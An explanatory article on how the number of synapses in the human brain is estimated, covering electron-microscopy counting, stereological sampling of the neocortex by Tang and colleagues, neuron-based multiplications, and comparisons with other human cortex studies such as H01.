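# How many synapses the human brain has, and how they are counted

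## What a synapse is and how a total is calculated

A synapse is a contact where one nerve cell passes signals to another. Published figures for the number of synapses in a human brain range from 100 trillion (10¹⁴) to 1,000 trillion (10¹⁵), often without a source. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015), a reference page, quotes the full range from a website that gives no citation or explanation. Nobody has counted the synapses in an entire human brain. Researchers either count them in tiny samples of tissue and scale up the result, or multiply the number of nerve cells by an average number of synapses per cell. Most of the tenfold spread comes from the choice of that average.

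### Chemical synapses and the need for electron microscopy

A nerve cell, or neuron, receives signals mainly through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them along a thinner fibre called an axon, which may branch and reach thousands of other cells. At a chemical synapse, the axon's ending holds vesicles, which are tiny sacs of a signalling chemical. An electrical impulse causes vesicles to release the chemical into the synaptic cleft, a gap of a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and it acts on the membrane on the other side. Some neurons also communicate through gap junctions, which let electric current pass directly. *Three-dimensional distribution of cortical synapses* (Anton-Sanchez, Bielza and colleagues, 2014) describes chemical synapses as the vast majority. In a brain total, "synapse" normally means the chemical kind.

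Under an electron microscope, a chemical synapse appears as vesicles on the sending side, a cleft, and dark-staining material along both membranes. The dark plate on the receiving side is called the postsynaptic density, and microscopists commonly count synapses by counting these plates. The plate's thickness also distinguishes two types of synapse. Frotscher, Studer and colleagues (2014) credit this distinction to the anatomist George Gray in *Fine structure of synapses on dendritic spines*. Asymmetric synapses, in which the plate is thicker than the material opposite it, are mostly excitatory, meaning they make the receiving neuron more likely to fire. Symmetric synapses, in which the material is similarly thick on both sides, are mostly inhibitory and make firing less likely.

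A total includes both types, although most synapses in the cortex are excitatory. In *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics in the human entorhinal cortex* (2025), Plaza-Alonso, Cano-Astorga and colleagues reconstructed 12,974 synapses from the entorhinal cortex, which links the hippocampus with the neocortex, the six-layered outer sheet of the cerebral hemispheres. About 94% of the synapses they analysed were asymmetric and 6% symmetric.

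Many excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, small protrusions from a dendrite that usually carry one synapse each. Spines are visible in a light microscope, but counting them is a poor substitute for counting synapses. Frotscher and colleagues point out that a spine can carry a second synapse on its neck, and synapses on the shaft of a dendrite or on a cell body have no spine at all. Spines that point towards or away from the observer are also hard to see against the dendrite. *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration* (2026), a modelling study, suggests that studies which count only spines may miss about two in three synapses for this reason.

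The contacts are too small for simpler methods. In Plaza-Alonso and colleagues' samples, the average excitatory contact had an area of about 0.12 square micrometres (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). A round contact of that area would be about 390 nanometres across. The nearest neighbouring synapse was, on average, 870 nanometres away. Nearly all of these contacts lie in the neuropil, the tangle of fine fibres that fills the space between cell bodies and blood vessels. A light microscope cannot separate details much closer than 200 nanometres, so it blurs the cleft and much of what surrounds it.

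Electron microscopy resolves the cleft but requires very thin slices. A conventional section is about 50 nanometres thick, according to Frotscher and colleagues, so a contact 390 nanometres across can appear in seven or eight consecutive sections. The number of dark plates seen in single sections is therefore not the number of synapses. Anton-Sanchez and colleagues avoided this problem by imaging a volume of tissue. They milled 20 nanometres off a block of rat cortex with an ion beam, photographed the fresh surface, and repeated the cycle a few hundred times for each sample. Their samples totalled about 4,500 cubic micrometres, roughly the volume of a cube 17 micrometres on a side, and contained about 4,000 synapses.

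### Scaling up by volume

One route from such a sample to a total multiplies the number of synapses per unit volume by the volume of the tissue:

total synapses = synapses per unit volume × volume

One synapse per cubic micrometre equals a billion (10⁹) per cubic millimetre. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues found an average of 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre, or 410 million per cubic millimetre, in the medial part of the entorhinal cortex. They cite a volume of roughly 730 to 1,100 cubic millimetres for the whole entorhinal cortex on one side of the brain. If the medial part is typical of the rest, multiplying the density by the volume gives roughly 300 to 450 billion synapses.

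This calculation needs adjusting because the images came only from neuropil, while the volume also includes cell bodies and blood vessels. Neuropil filled between 86% and 96% of the tissue, depending on the layer. If it makes up 90% of the whole volume, the estimate falls to between 2.7 × 10¹¹ and 4.1 × 10¹¹ synapses. The analysed samples came from three people and covered about 20,000 cubic micrometres, roughly one forty-millionth of a single entorhinal cortex.

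A small block of tissue can represent its surroundings fairly well because synapses do not clump much. Anton-Sanchez and colleagues found that synapses in rat cortex lie almost at random, except that two cannot occupy the same place, and most of the human samples also fitted a random scatter. But a block from one layer cannot represent a different layer. In the same rats, which were two weeks old, the average density ranged from 0.47 synapses per cubic micrometre in layer VI to 1.22 in layer IV, so scaling up from layer IV alone would give over two and a half times the total that layer VI gives.

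### Scaling up by neurons

The more familiar route starts from cells:

total synapses = number of neurons × average synapses per neuron

For decades, the usual figure given for the number of neurons in the human brain was 100 billion. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports an informal survey in which most senior neuroscientists thought the number of cells in the brain was settled, but none could name an original reference for it. Herculano-Houzel was also part of the group that published the first direct count of cells in the whole brain, in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009).

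Neurons are packed so unevenly that sampling a whole brain under the microscope is laborious. Azevedo and colleagues instead turned the brain into a uniform liquid. They took four preserved brains, from men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, divided them into regions, and ground each region in detergent to break up the cells while leaving their nuclei intact. They shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, counted the stained nuclei in a tiny known volume, and scaled up to the full volume to get the number of cells, assuming one nucleus per cell. To identify the neurons, they added an antibody to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and checked what fraction of at least 500 nuclei it labelled. The process took four to six weeks per brain.

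The average was 86 billion neurons. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain beneath the hemispheres, makes up a tenth of the brain's mass but holds four-fifths of its neurons.

| Region | Neurons (billions) | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 69.03 | 80% |
| Cerebral cortex | 16.34 | 19% |
| Rest of the brain | 0.69 | under 1% |
| Total | 86.06 | 100% |

The method misses Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, and certain neurons in the brainstem, because NeuN does not label them. This hardly affects a count of neurons. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) gives only 28 million Purkinje cells. The omission would matter a good deal in a count of synapses, because a single Purkinje cell receives more than 100,000.

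Four brains are also a very small sample. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that their counts are compatible with a true average of 73 to 99 billion neurons. When Goriely applied the same calculation to a later study of five elderly women, which used the same technique, the range was 61 to 73 billion. The two ranges meet only at 73 billion, and Goriely found that age, sex and brain weight did not clearly explain the difference.

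Stereology, a family of methods for estimating three-dimensional quantities from thin sections, tends to give higher neuron counts. Walløe and colleagues report about 19 billion neurons in the neocortex of women and 23 billion in that of men, from a study of 94 Danes whose individual counts ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion. They also report 109 billion granule cells in the cerebellum, where these small cells make up nearly all the neurons. Together, these figures imply a total of about 130 billion neurons in the whole brain. The highest of these estimates is about twice the lowest, which is too small a difference to explain a tenfold disagreement about synapses.

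### What the familiar products assume

With 100 billion neurons and 10,000 synapses per neuron, the arithmetic is

10¹¹ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁵

With 1,000 synapses per neuron it is

10¹¹ × 10³ = 10¹⁴

The lowest and highest published totals come from the same multiplication. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* gives the smaller total, and Nowinski's *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) uses the larger in one estimate of the computer storage needed for a complete map of human synapses. Using 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion lowers either total by only 14%.

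Ten thousand synapses is a reasonable order of magnitude for a neuron in the cerebral cortex, where a common average is 7,000. Multiplying this figure by the number of neurons in the whole brain assumes that the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons also have 10,000 synapses each. Of the resulting 8.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 6.9 × 10¹⁴ would be in the cerebellum and only 1.6 × 10¹⁴ in the cerebral cortex. Using the same 10,000 synapses per neuron, Nowinski estimates that the cerebellum needs more than five times as much storage as the cortex.

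Granule cells receive far fewer excitatory inputs than cortical neurons. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria*, a review of how cerebellar damage disturbs movement, gives a figure of four or five per cell, all from mossy fibres, the axons that bring signals into the cerebellum from elsewhere. *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells* (2026) examined 53 directly reconstructed mouse granule cells whose receiving branches all ended on mossy fibre terminals inside the imaged block, and found an average of 4.0 terminals per cell.

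At four or five inputs each, 69 billion granule cells have roughly 3 × 10¹¹ excitatory synapses, some two thousand times fewer than the 6.9 × 10¹⁴ implied by the cortical average of 10,000 per cell. Inhibitory contacts from neighbouring cells add to the figure, but the total per cell stays far below 10,000. Replacing the cortical average with the granule cells' own count removes about four-fifths of the quadrillion. The cerebellum still has many synapses, because its total also includes the inputs to Purkinje cells, which require a separate estimate.

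The average of 1,000 synapses per neuron is too low for cortical neurons and far too high for granule cells, but it is closer to the whole-brain average than 10,000 is. If 19% of neurons receive 10,000 synapses each and 80% receive four, the average is about 1,900, before counting synapses on Purkinje cells and the remaining neurons. Multiplying the number of neurons by 1,000 may therefore give a total close to a defensible one.

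### Which neurons, and which end of the synapse

A figure for "synapses per neuron" is meaningful only if it specifies which neurons it covers. Even within the cortex, the number varies widely. The model pyramidal neuron (the main excitatory type) in *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms* has about 26,000 excitatory and 2,900 inhibitory synapses, roughly four times the common cortical average.

The average number of synapses per neuron also depends on the neuron count used to calculate it. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024), a review, compares three studies of the cerebral cortex, with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. The common figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron goes with a neocortex of about 20 billion neurons, which gives a total of 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Multiplying 7,000 by Azevedo and colleagues' 16.34 billion neurons lowers the total to 1.1 × 10¹⁴, although the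 actual number of synapses is the same. An average obtained by dividing synapses by neurons gives back the original total only when it is multiplied by the same neuron count.

Each synapse is an output of one neuron and an input to another, so a total must count either inputs throughout or outputs throughout. A granule cell has four or five excitatory inputs but many more outputs. *Modulation, Plasticity and Pathophysiology of the Parallel Fiber-Purkinje Cell Synapse* (Hoxha, Tempia and colleagues, 2016) reports that each granule cell's axon forms about 300 synapses onto Purkinje cells in the rat. Adding those 300 to a total that already includes the inputs to Purkinje cells would count them twice.

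The two ways of counting should give the same total. The rat has about 92 million granule cells, and 300 outputs from each would make 28 billion synapses onto Purkinje cells. Hoxha and colleagues put the total at about 60 billion. A factor-of-two difference in a well-studied laboratory animal gives some idea of how rough such averages are.

Nowinski halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron to avoid double counting. That is right if the average includes both the inputs and the outputs of each neuron, but wrong if the average is a total divided by the number of neurons, since that total counts each synapse only once. Nowinski's own figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron shows the problem. It matches a textbook total of 10¹⁴ synapses divided by 10¹¹ neurons, but the halved formula gives 5 × 10¹³, half that total.

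The cortical average of 7,000 synapses per neuron is also a quotient of this kind. Its numerator is an estimate of all the synapses in the neocortex, which researchers made by sampling tissue and scaling up by volume. A cortical total calculated by multiplying this average by the number of neurons is therefore only as accurate as that sampling.

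## Counting synapses in the neocortex by sampling

The figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron comes from a study of five brains. Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2001), in *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, estimated that a young man's neocortex has 164 trillion synapses (1.64 × 10¹⁴) on average. Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2003), in *Stereology of Neuronal Connections*, later described the procedure in full and gave the results for each brain, which averaged 165 trillion. As in the entorhinal estimate above, they multiplied the number of synapses per unit volume by the volume. But they sampled tissue at random from the whole neocortex, so every part was equally likely to be examined.

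### Measuring the volume and choosing the tissue

The five men had an average age of 21.8 and no record of neurological or psychiatric illness. The researchers took one hemisphere of each brain at random, marked the frontal, temporal, parietal and occipital regions on its surface in different colours, and cut it into slices about 7 millimetres thick. They then laid a transparent sheet printed with a regular grid of points over each slice and counted the points that fell on the neocortex. The volume follows from what stereologists call Cavalieri's principle:

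V = t × (a/p) × ΣP

Here t is the thickness of a slice, a/p is the area that each point represents, and ΣP is the number of points that hit the neocortex. If the points were a centimetre apart, each would represent one square centimetre, and each hit on a slice 0.7 centimetres thick would add 0.7 cubic centimetres. About 420 hits would give 295 cubic centimetres for one hemisphere. Doubling this gives 590 for both hemispheres, the average that Tang and colleagues found. Their estimated error in the volume averaged 2.7% per brain.

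To count synapses, they took every second slice and cut two small blocks from random positions in each of the four regions, eight per brain. Earlier studies had usually examined a typical-looking part of a region, or the sections in which synapses showed up best, so their results hold only for the tissue examined. Marner (2012), whose medical thesis covers the same methods, observes that even people who try to choose at random tend to choose larger or healthier-looking areas, just as they tend to pick seven when asked for a number between one and ten. Stereologists therefore use dice or tables of random numbers.

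### Counting each synapse once

The researchers stained the tissue to darken the synapses, embedded it in resin and cut ribbons of consecutive sections, each 50 to 90 nanometres thick. They photographed the same spot in two neighbouring sections and looked for postsynaptic densities, the dark plates on the receiving side of each synapse. They used an average of 32 pairs of photographs per brain, or four per block.

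The second photograph prevents a bias towards large synapses. Suppose a piece of tissue cut into 100 sections contains 100 large synapses, each spanning eight sections, and 100 small ones, each spanning two. An average section then shows eight large synapses and two small ones, so large synapses make up half the population but four-fifths of what appears under the microscope. Counting all ten outlines, or profiles, as separate synapses and multiplying by 100 sections would give 1,000 synapses, five times the true number. Examining more sections would not help, because the same error would recur in each.

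A disector is a pair of parallel sections in which an observer counts an object only if it appears in the first but not in the second. Every synapse, large or small, has exactly one last section, so it is counted only once as the observer moves through the tissue in one direction. In the imaginary tissue, an average pair would yield one large synapse and one small one, and multiplying these two by 100 gives the correct total of 200.

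Tang and colleagues applied the rule in both directions, counting synapses in section A that were missing from section B and then the reverse, which roughly doubled the number counted from the same photographs. They also drew a frame on each photograph and ignored any plate that touched either of two chosen sides. This way, a plate on a border would be counted only once if identical frames covered the whole section. Some synapses have a plate with a gap in it and can look like two synapses in one section and one in the next, so the researchers subtracted these duplicates.

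On average, the photographs from each brain contained 525 profiles, of which only 288 counted as synapses under the rule. If the researchers had counted every profile as a separate synapse, their total would have been about 300 trillion.

An older alternative to the disector removes the bias by dividing the number of profiles by the average size of the synapses. In the imaginary tissue, ten profiles divided by an average span of five sections also gives two. Tang and colleagues object that such methods treat synapses as flat round discs, whereas many are curved or perforated. The objection is sound in principle, but it may make little difference to a total. DeFelipe, Marco and colleagues (1999), in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the cerebral cortex*, used both methods on the same human temporal cortex, got similar results and found the older one easier to apply.

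To use the disector, the observer must be able to recognise every profile of an object and must know the thickness of the sections, according to *Total Number Is Important* (Napper, 2018), a review of the method's use in rodent brains. Tang and colleagues measured thickness from accidental folds, since the narrowest fold in a section is twice as wide as the section is thick. If the sections were 10% thicker than measured, the true number of synapses per unit volume would be about 9% lower than the estimate.

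How reliably the observers recognised synapses is harder to check, and one of the published measurements raises some doubt. The average synapse in the five brains had a height of 117 nanometres, measured at right angles to the sections. A round contact 390 nanometres across, the average size in Plaza-Alonso and colleagues' entorhinal samples, would have an average height of about 300 nanometres if it lay at a random angle. Faint edges that did not register as profiles could explain part of the gap, and would not change the count. But if the observers saw a synapse in one section and overlooked it in the next, they counted it wrongly, which raised the total. Synapses that they overlooked in both sections would lower the total, so the net effect is unknown.

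### Correcting for shrinkage and multiplying

The researchers measured volume on slices of the hemisphere, but they counted synapses in tissue that had since passed through alcohol, acetone and resin. This treatment shrinks the tissue and packs the same synapses into less space. To correct for it, they measured the cross-sectional area of each block before and after processing, and calculated

volume shrinkage = 1 − (area after ÷ area before)^(3/2)

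The exponent converts a change in area into a change in volume, on the assumption that the tissue shrinks equally in all directions. The average loss was 22%, so a cubic millimetre of the original neocortex occupied only 0.78 cubic millimetres in the resin. The shrunken tissue held about 0.36 synapses per cubic micrometre, which corresponds to 0.28 before processing. The total is then

5.9 × 10¹⁴ µm³ × 0.28 synapses per µm³ = 1.65 × 10¹⁴ synapses

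Without the correction for shrinkage, the estimate would have been about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Tang and colleagues note that earlier electron microscopy studies had ignored shrinkage, and Marner warns that even careful researchers can only partly account for it.

The researchers photographed undamaged tissue near the corners of the sections, whether or not it contained cell bodies or blood vessels. The figure of 0.28 is therefore an average for the whole neocortex, so this calculation, unlike the entorhinal one, needs no separate allowance for neuropil.

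| Brain | Neocortex (cm³) | Synapses counted | Synapses per µm³ | Total synapses (trillions) | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 621 | 358 | 0.29 | 183 | 7,220 |
| 2 | 532 | 276 | 0.24 | 130 | 5,440 |
| 3 | 657 | 328 | 0.26 | 172 | 8,580 |
| 4 | 545 | 268 | 0.27 | 145 | 6,970 |
| 5 | 594 | 210 | 0.32 | 193 | 6,510 |
| Average | 590 | 288 | 0.28 | 165 | 6,940 |

### How far 288 synapses can be trusted

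Each synapse counted represents about 570 billion in the brain. The researchers counted synapses in roughly 1,000 cubic micrometres of tissue per brain, the volume of a cube 10 micrometres on a side.

If synapses lie almost at random, as Anton-Sanchez and colleagues found in rats, a count of 288 has a chance error of only about 6%. Tang and colleagues put the actual error for a single brain at about 14%. Most of the extra error comes from differences between blocks, so more photographs of the same eight blocks would have reduced it only slightly. The 2001 paper identifies the blocks as the main source of both variation and work.

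In brain 5, the two blocks from the occipital region gave 0.61 synapses per cubic micrometre, compared with 0.16 to 0.27 in the occipital regions of the other four brains. The value is based on 68 counted synapses, so its chance error is about 12%, which is too small to explain the gap. Both blocks may have come from an unusually dense patch, or the preparation may have gone wrong. Whatever the reason, these two blocks raise the total for brain 5 considerably. The occipital region accounts for 55 trillion of that brain's 193 trillion synapses, although it makes up only 15% of the volume.

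Replacing 0.61 with the average of the other four occipital values would lower the estimate for brain 5 to about 158 trillion synapses. The average for all five brains would also fall to about 158 trillion, a change of only 4%. Comparisons between regions depend much more on this one value. In the published averages, the occipital region has more synapses per cubic micrometre than the frontal region (0.30 against 0.24), but with the replacement it would have slightly fewer.

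The totals for the five brains range from 130 to 193 trillion. The 2001 paper attributes 66% of the variance between brains to the imprecision of the estimates. The remaining third corresponds to real differences between people of about 10% around the average. If the five men are treated as a random sample of young men, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is roughly 132 to 197 trillion. This interval does not cover errors that affect all five brains alike, such as a mistaken shrinkage correction or synapses that the observers consistently failed to recognise.

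Decay after death could cause another such error, because up to two and a half days passed before the brains were put in preservative. The researchers tested this on the brains of one dog, one cow and three pigs, which they kept in conditions like those in a mortuary. After two days, the number of synapses per unit volume had fallen by 3.9%, which was not statistically significant. With only five animals tested, the true loss could be somewhat larger, but correcting for 3.9% would raise the human total only to about 172 trillion.

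### Whom the five brains represent

All five brains came from young men, and they were large. Pakkenberg and Gundersen's *Neocortical neuron number in humans* (1997), the source of the neuron counts from 94 Danes mentioned earlier, covers ages from about 20 to 90. Its average regional volumes, which Walløe and colleagues report, add up to about 514 cubic centimetres of neocortex in men and 437 in women, compared with 590 in the five brains. Age explains some of the difference, because the neocortex loses volume over adult life.

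At 0.28 synapses per cubic micrometre, the smaller volumes would hold about 144 trillion synapses in men and 122 trillion in women. At 6,940 synapses per neuron, the 19 billion neurons that Pakkenberg and Gundersen found in the average woman would have 132 trillion. These extrapolations assume that women have as many synapses per unit volume or per neuron as the five men did. The evidence on that is poor. *The Sexual Dimorphic Synapse*, a review, cites one study of temporal cortex that found more synapses per unit volume in men and another that found two to three times as many in women.

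The men's youth is probably less of a problem. Huttenlocher (1979), in *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex*, found that the number of synapses per unit volume peaks at age one to two, about 50% above the adult average, and declines between the ages of 2 and 16. The five men, whose average age was 21.8, were past this decline. Pakkenberg and Gundersen found that people lose about 10% of their neocortical neurons between the ages of 20 and 90, so older people may have fewer synapses in total, but Tang and colleagues had no older brains to compare.

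### The origins of 7,000 per neuron and 0.15 quadrillion

Tang and colleagues calculated synapses per neuron by dividing each brain's synapses by its number of neocortical neurons, which they took from Pakkenberg and Gundersen's work. The average was 6,940, which is the source of the familiar 7,000. This average corresponds to about 24 billion neurons per brain. Multiplying 7,000 by the usual figure of 20 billion neurons therefore gives 140 trillion synapses, 15% less than the original total of 165 trillion. Other neuron counts would have produced quite different ratios. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three average counts, and dividing 165 trillion synapses by each gives ratios from about 7,900 to 16,000 per neuron.

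Many authors instead cite *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, 2003), which puts the total at approximately 150 trillion. The BioNumbers database entry *Number of synapses in cortex* credits this paper and does not mention Tang. The figure is almost certainly not a second count. The paper summarises earlier stereological studies, and two of its authors, Nyengaard and Gundersen, had worked on the 2001 count. Marner, a third author, later gave the neocortical total as 164 trillion and cited Tang's 2001 paper for it.

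The lower figure of 150 trillion may be a loose rounding of 164 trillion, which strictly rounds to 0.16 quadrillion. It may instead come from multiplying 7,000 synapses per neuron by 21 billion neurons, the midpoint of Pakkenberg and Gundersen's averages for women and men, which gives 147 trillion. Either way, the two figures are versions of one result, so neither can be used to confirm the other.

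Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues also write that ageing affects all the structures they discuss, and that sex has a larger effect. As evidence, they cite differences of less than 10% in neuron number between the ages of 20 and 90, and a large loss of insulated nerve fibres in old age. Glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, averaged 39 billion in young people and 36 billion in people around 89, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tang's five brains cannot support the same claim about synapses, because none came from women or old people.

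## Checking the neocortical count against other electron microscopy

Other electron microscopy studies of human cortex provide a check on the figure of 165 trillion. None of them sampled the whole neocortex, but multiplying their synapse densities by 590 cubic centimetres, the average neocortical volume of Tang's five men, gives totals from 90 trillion to 650 trillion. This more than sevenfold range comes entirely from differences in density.

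### What the other studies measured

The highest and oldest figure comes from Huttenlocher's *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex*. It covers 21 brains, from newborns to people of 90, but only layer 3 of the middle frontal gyrus, one fold of the frontal lobe. Between the ages of 16 and 72, the average was 1.105 synapses per cubic micrometre, with a standard error of 0.04. The infant peak was about 50% higher, which would be roughly 1.66.

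Plaza-Alonso and colleagues found 0.41 in their entorhinal samples. They milled the tissue with an ion beam and photographed it, the same method Anton-Sanchez and colleagues used in rats. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues compare their result with figures from this method in layer III of other areas: 0.44 in the area that handles touch, 0.45 in the primary visual area, 0.49 in the middle temporal and anterior cingulate areas, and 0.54 to 0.76 at the tip of the temporal lobe.

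*Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain* (Cano-Astorga, Merchan-Perez and DeFelipe, 2026) is a newer study from the same laboratory. It examined layer III of the middle temporal area in tissue that surgeons had removed from eight people with epilepsy. Samples from the three patients with corpora amylacea, round deposits made mostly of glucose chains, held 0.33 to 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre. Samples from the five without deposits held 0.58 to 0.77.

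In *Volume electron microscopy reveals 3D synaptic nanoarchitecture in postmortem human prefrontal cortex*, Glausier, Bouchet-Marquis and colleagues (2024) found 0.39 in layer 3 of the prefrontal cortex of one person with no brain disorder. The block they fully reconstructed contained only about 25 synapses, so the chance error is around 20%.

By far the largest sample is H01, a slab of cortex 170 micrometres thick from the middle temporal gyrus of a 45-year-old woman. Surgeons removed it to reach the source of her epilepsy in the hippocampus beneath. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, 2024) cut it into 5,019 sections and trained software to find the synapses. The software detected 149.9 million in 1.05 cubic millimetres. After allowing for its errors, they estimate 102.5 million excitatory and 50.3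 million inhibitory synapses, or a total of 0.146 per cubic micrometre.

Only Tang and colleagues estimated a total for the neocortex. The other totals in the table are the synapse densities from each study multiplied by 590 cubic centimetres.

| Study | Tissue | Synapses per µm³ | Implied neocortical total (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Random blocks from the whole neocortex, five men | 0.28 | 1.65 × 10¹⁴ (published) |
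| Huttenlocher | Layer 3, middle frontal gyrus, adults | 1.105 | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Plaza-Alonso and colleagues | Entorhinal neuropil, three people | 0.41 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Other areas cited by Plaza-Alonso and colleagues | Layer III neuropil | 0.44–0.76 | 2.6–4.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Cano-Astorga and colleagues, no deposits | Temporal layer III neuropil, five patients | 0.58–0.77 | 3.4–4.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Cano-Astorga and colleagues, with deposits | Temporal layer III neuropil, three patients | 0.33–0.41 | 1.9–2.4 × 10¹⁴ |
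| Glausier and colleagues | Prefrontal layer 3 neuropil, one person | 0.39 | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues (H01) | All temporal layers and some white matter, one patient | 0.146 | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |

### Why the 1979 figure is so high

The choice of region and layer probably does not explain Huttenlocher's high count. Glausier and colleagues sampled the same layer of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which includes much of the middle frontal gyrus, and found about a third as many synapses per unit volume. Even if chance had lowered their count by twice the expected error, the true value would be only about half of Huttenlocher's.

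Shrinkage, which early studies ignored, could account for part of the excess. Correcting for a 22% loss of volume, like the one in Tang's blocks, would reduce 1.105 to 0.86.

The method of counting may matter more. Huttenlocher measured the density of synaptic profiles, which over-represent large synapses. The usual remedy for researchers who work from single sections is the size-frequency method, the older alternative to the disector described above:

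synapses per unit volume = profiles per unit area ÷ average diameter of a synapse

If a section shows an average of 0.16 synapse profiles per square micrometre, and synapses are 0.4 micrometres across, the tissue has 0.4 synapses per cubic micrometre. The density is the number of profiles per unit area divided by the diameter, so any error in the diameter changes the result. Researchers who took the synapses to be 0.2 micrometres across would report 0.8 synapses per cubic micrometre.

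When used carefully, the method does not seem to inflate counts. It agreed with the disector in the comparison by DeFelipe and colleagues, and in the entorhinal cortex it has given lower figures than three-dimensional counting. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues found 0.40 synapses per cubic micrometre in layer III and 0.35 to 0.41 in the two parts of layer V, while an earlier single-section study they cite found 0.32 in layer III and 0.27 in layer V. However, the people in the earlier study were older, and more time had passed before their brains were preserved, so the difference may not be due to the method.

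A threefold excess therefore needs a further cause. Huttenlocher may have counted each profile as a whole synapse. Multiplying 0.86 by the ratio of synapses to profiles in Tang's photographs (288 to 525) gives 0.47, which is close to the three-dimensional counts. This explanation is a guess, and the ratio would differ for sections of another thickness, but two ordinary errors are enough to turn a total of about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ into 6.5 × 10¹⁴.

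The small standard error does not rule out a mistake common to all the brains, because it reflects only how closely the counts from different brains agreed. Comparisons between ages are safer, because such a mistake largely cancels out.

### Neuropil and shrinkage

The ion-beam figures are for neuropil alone, while Tang's 0.28 is for whole tissue. Applying the same 90% allowance as before lowers the entorhinal figure from 0.41 to 0.37 and the implied total from 2.4 × 10¹⁴ to 2.2 × 10¹⁴. Sampling neuropil also leaves out the synapses on cell bodies, but Shapson-Coe and colleagues found only 0.4% of synapses there in H01, compared with 99.4% on dendrites.

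Most of the remaining gap between 0.37 and 0.28 comes from the corrections for shrinkage. Before correction, Tang's resin-embedded tissue held about 0.36 synapses per cubic micrometre, and the entorhinal average was 0.42 in neuropil, or about 0.38 in whole tissue. The uncorrected whole-tissue densities were therefore almost the same. Tang's correction then lowered the figure by 22%, while Plaza-Alonso and colleagues lowered theirs by about 2%.

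Each correction could be right for its own tissue, since the teams prepared their samples differently. Cano-Astorga and colleagues measured the area of their sections before and after processing and calculated a volume loss of 10%. If Tang's blocks had shrunk by that much, the neocortical total would be 1.9 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

### Region, layer, age and delay after death

The other ion-beam figures stay well above Tang's even after adjusting for neuropil. They all come from layer III, and a single layer can be a poor guide to a region. The entorhinal averages ranged only from 0.35 to 0.47 between layers, a difference that was not statistically significant. But *Three-dimensional synaptic organization of the human hippocampal CA1 field* (Montero-Crespo, Dominguez-Alvaro and colleagues, 2020) reports a range of 0.45 to 0.99 between layers in the hippocampus, with an average of 0.67. Sampling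 only the densest layer there would overestimate the average by almost half. These figures are not in the table because the hippocampus is not neocortex.

The figures also differ by region: within layer III, the highest figure from the tip of the temporal lobe is 70% above the one from the touch area. Tang sampled blocks at random, which averages over such differences.

Age matters less, at least among adults. Huttenlocher found no change between ages 16 and 72, and the average for four people aged 74 to 90 was only 13% lower.

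The effect of delay after death is harder to determine. Rollenhagen and Lübke (2025), in *The synaptic organization of the human temporal lobe neocortex*, consider post-mortem brains only partly suitable for this work because membranes break down before a pathologist can remove the tissue. Their surgical samples were in preservative within three or four minutes. The delay was far longer for the brains in Tang's study, though the test on animal brains suggested that few synapses were lost as a result.

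One laboratory has examined layer III of the middle temporal area in both autopsy and surgical tissue, which allows a closer comparison. The autopsy samples gave 0.49 synapses per cubic micrometre, and the five surgical samples without deposits averaged 0.69, or 40% more. If delay caused the whole difference and affected Tang's brains equally, their total would rise to about 2.3 × 10¹⁴. However, the samples came from different people, and all the surgical patients had epilepsy. Glausier and colleagues also list published counts of up to 0.76 in autopsy tissue and 0.74 in surgical tissue, so autopsy tissue can also give high counts.

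Surgical tissue has its own weakness, because surgeons rarely remove cortex from healthy people. The three patients with corpora amylacea averaged 0.37, little more than half the average of the other five. Cano-Astorga and colleagues also found a loss of neurons in this group, and the changes extended well beyond the deposits. With so few patients, the size of the effect is uncertain, but disease can evidently change the count as much as any choice of method.

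### Why H01 has so few synapses

H01 comes from the same gyrus as those surgical samples, but it has about a fifth as many synapses per unit volume as the five samples without deposits. This is partly because its volume of 1.05 cubic millimetres covers the whole slab, including cell bodies, which take up about 9% of the tissue, and white matter at one end, which consists largely of insulated axons and has very few synapses.

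In a selection of axons that people checked by hand, the software had also missed 11% of excitatory synapses and 35% of inhibitory ones, and about 3% of its detections were false. Correcting the detected numbers directly for these error rates gives about 179 million synapses, more than the published estimate of 153 million. Even 179 million would mean only 0.17 synapses per cubic micrometre and a neocortical total of 1.0 × 10¹⁴.

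The software's split between excitatory and inhibitory synapses is more doubtful than its total. A third of the synapses in H01 are inhibitory by the corrected estimate, compared with 6% in the entorhinal cortex and 20% in the small prefrontal block. Labelling an excitatory synapse as inhibitory leaves the total unchanged, but it affects how many missed synapses should be added back.

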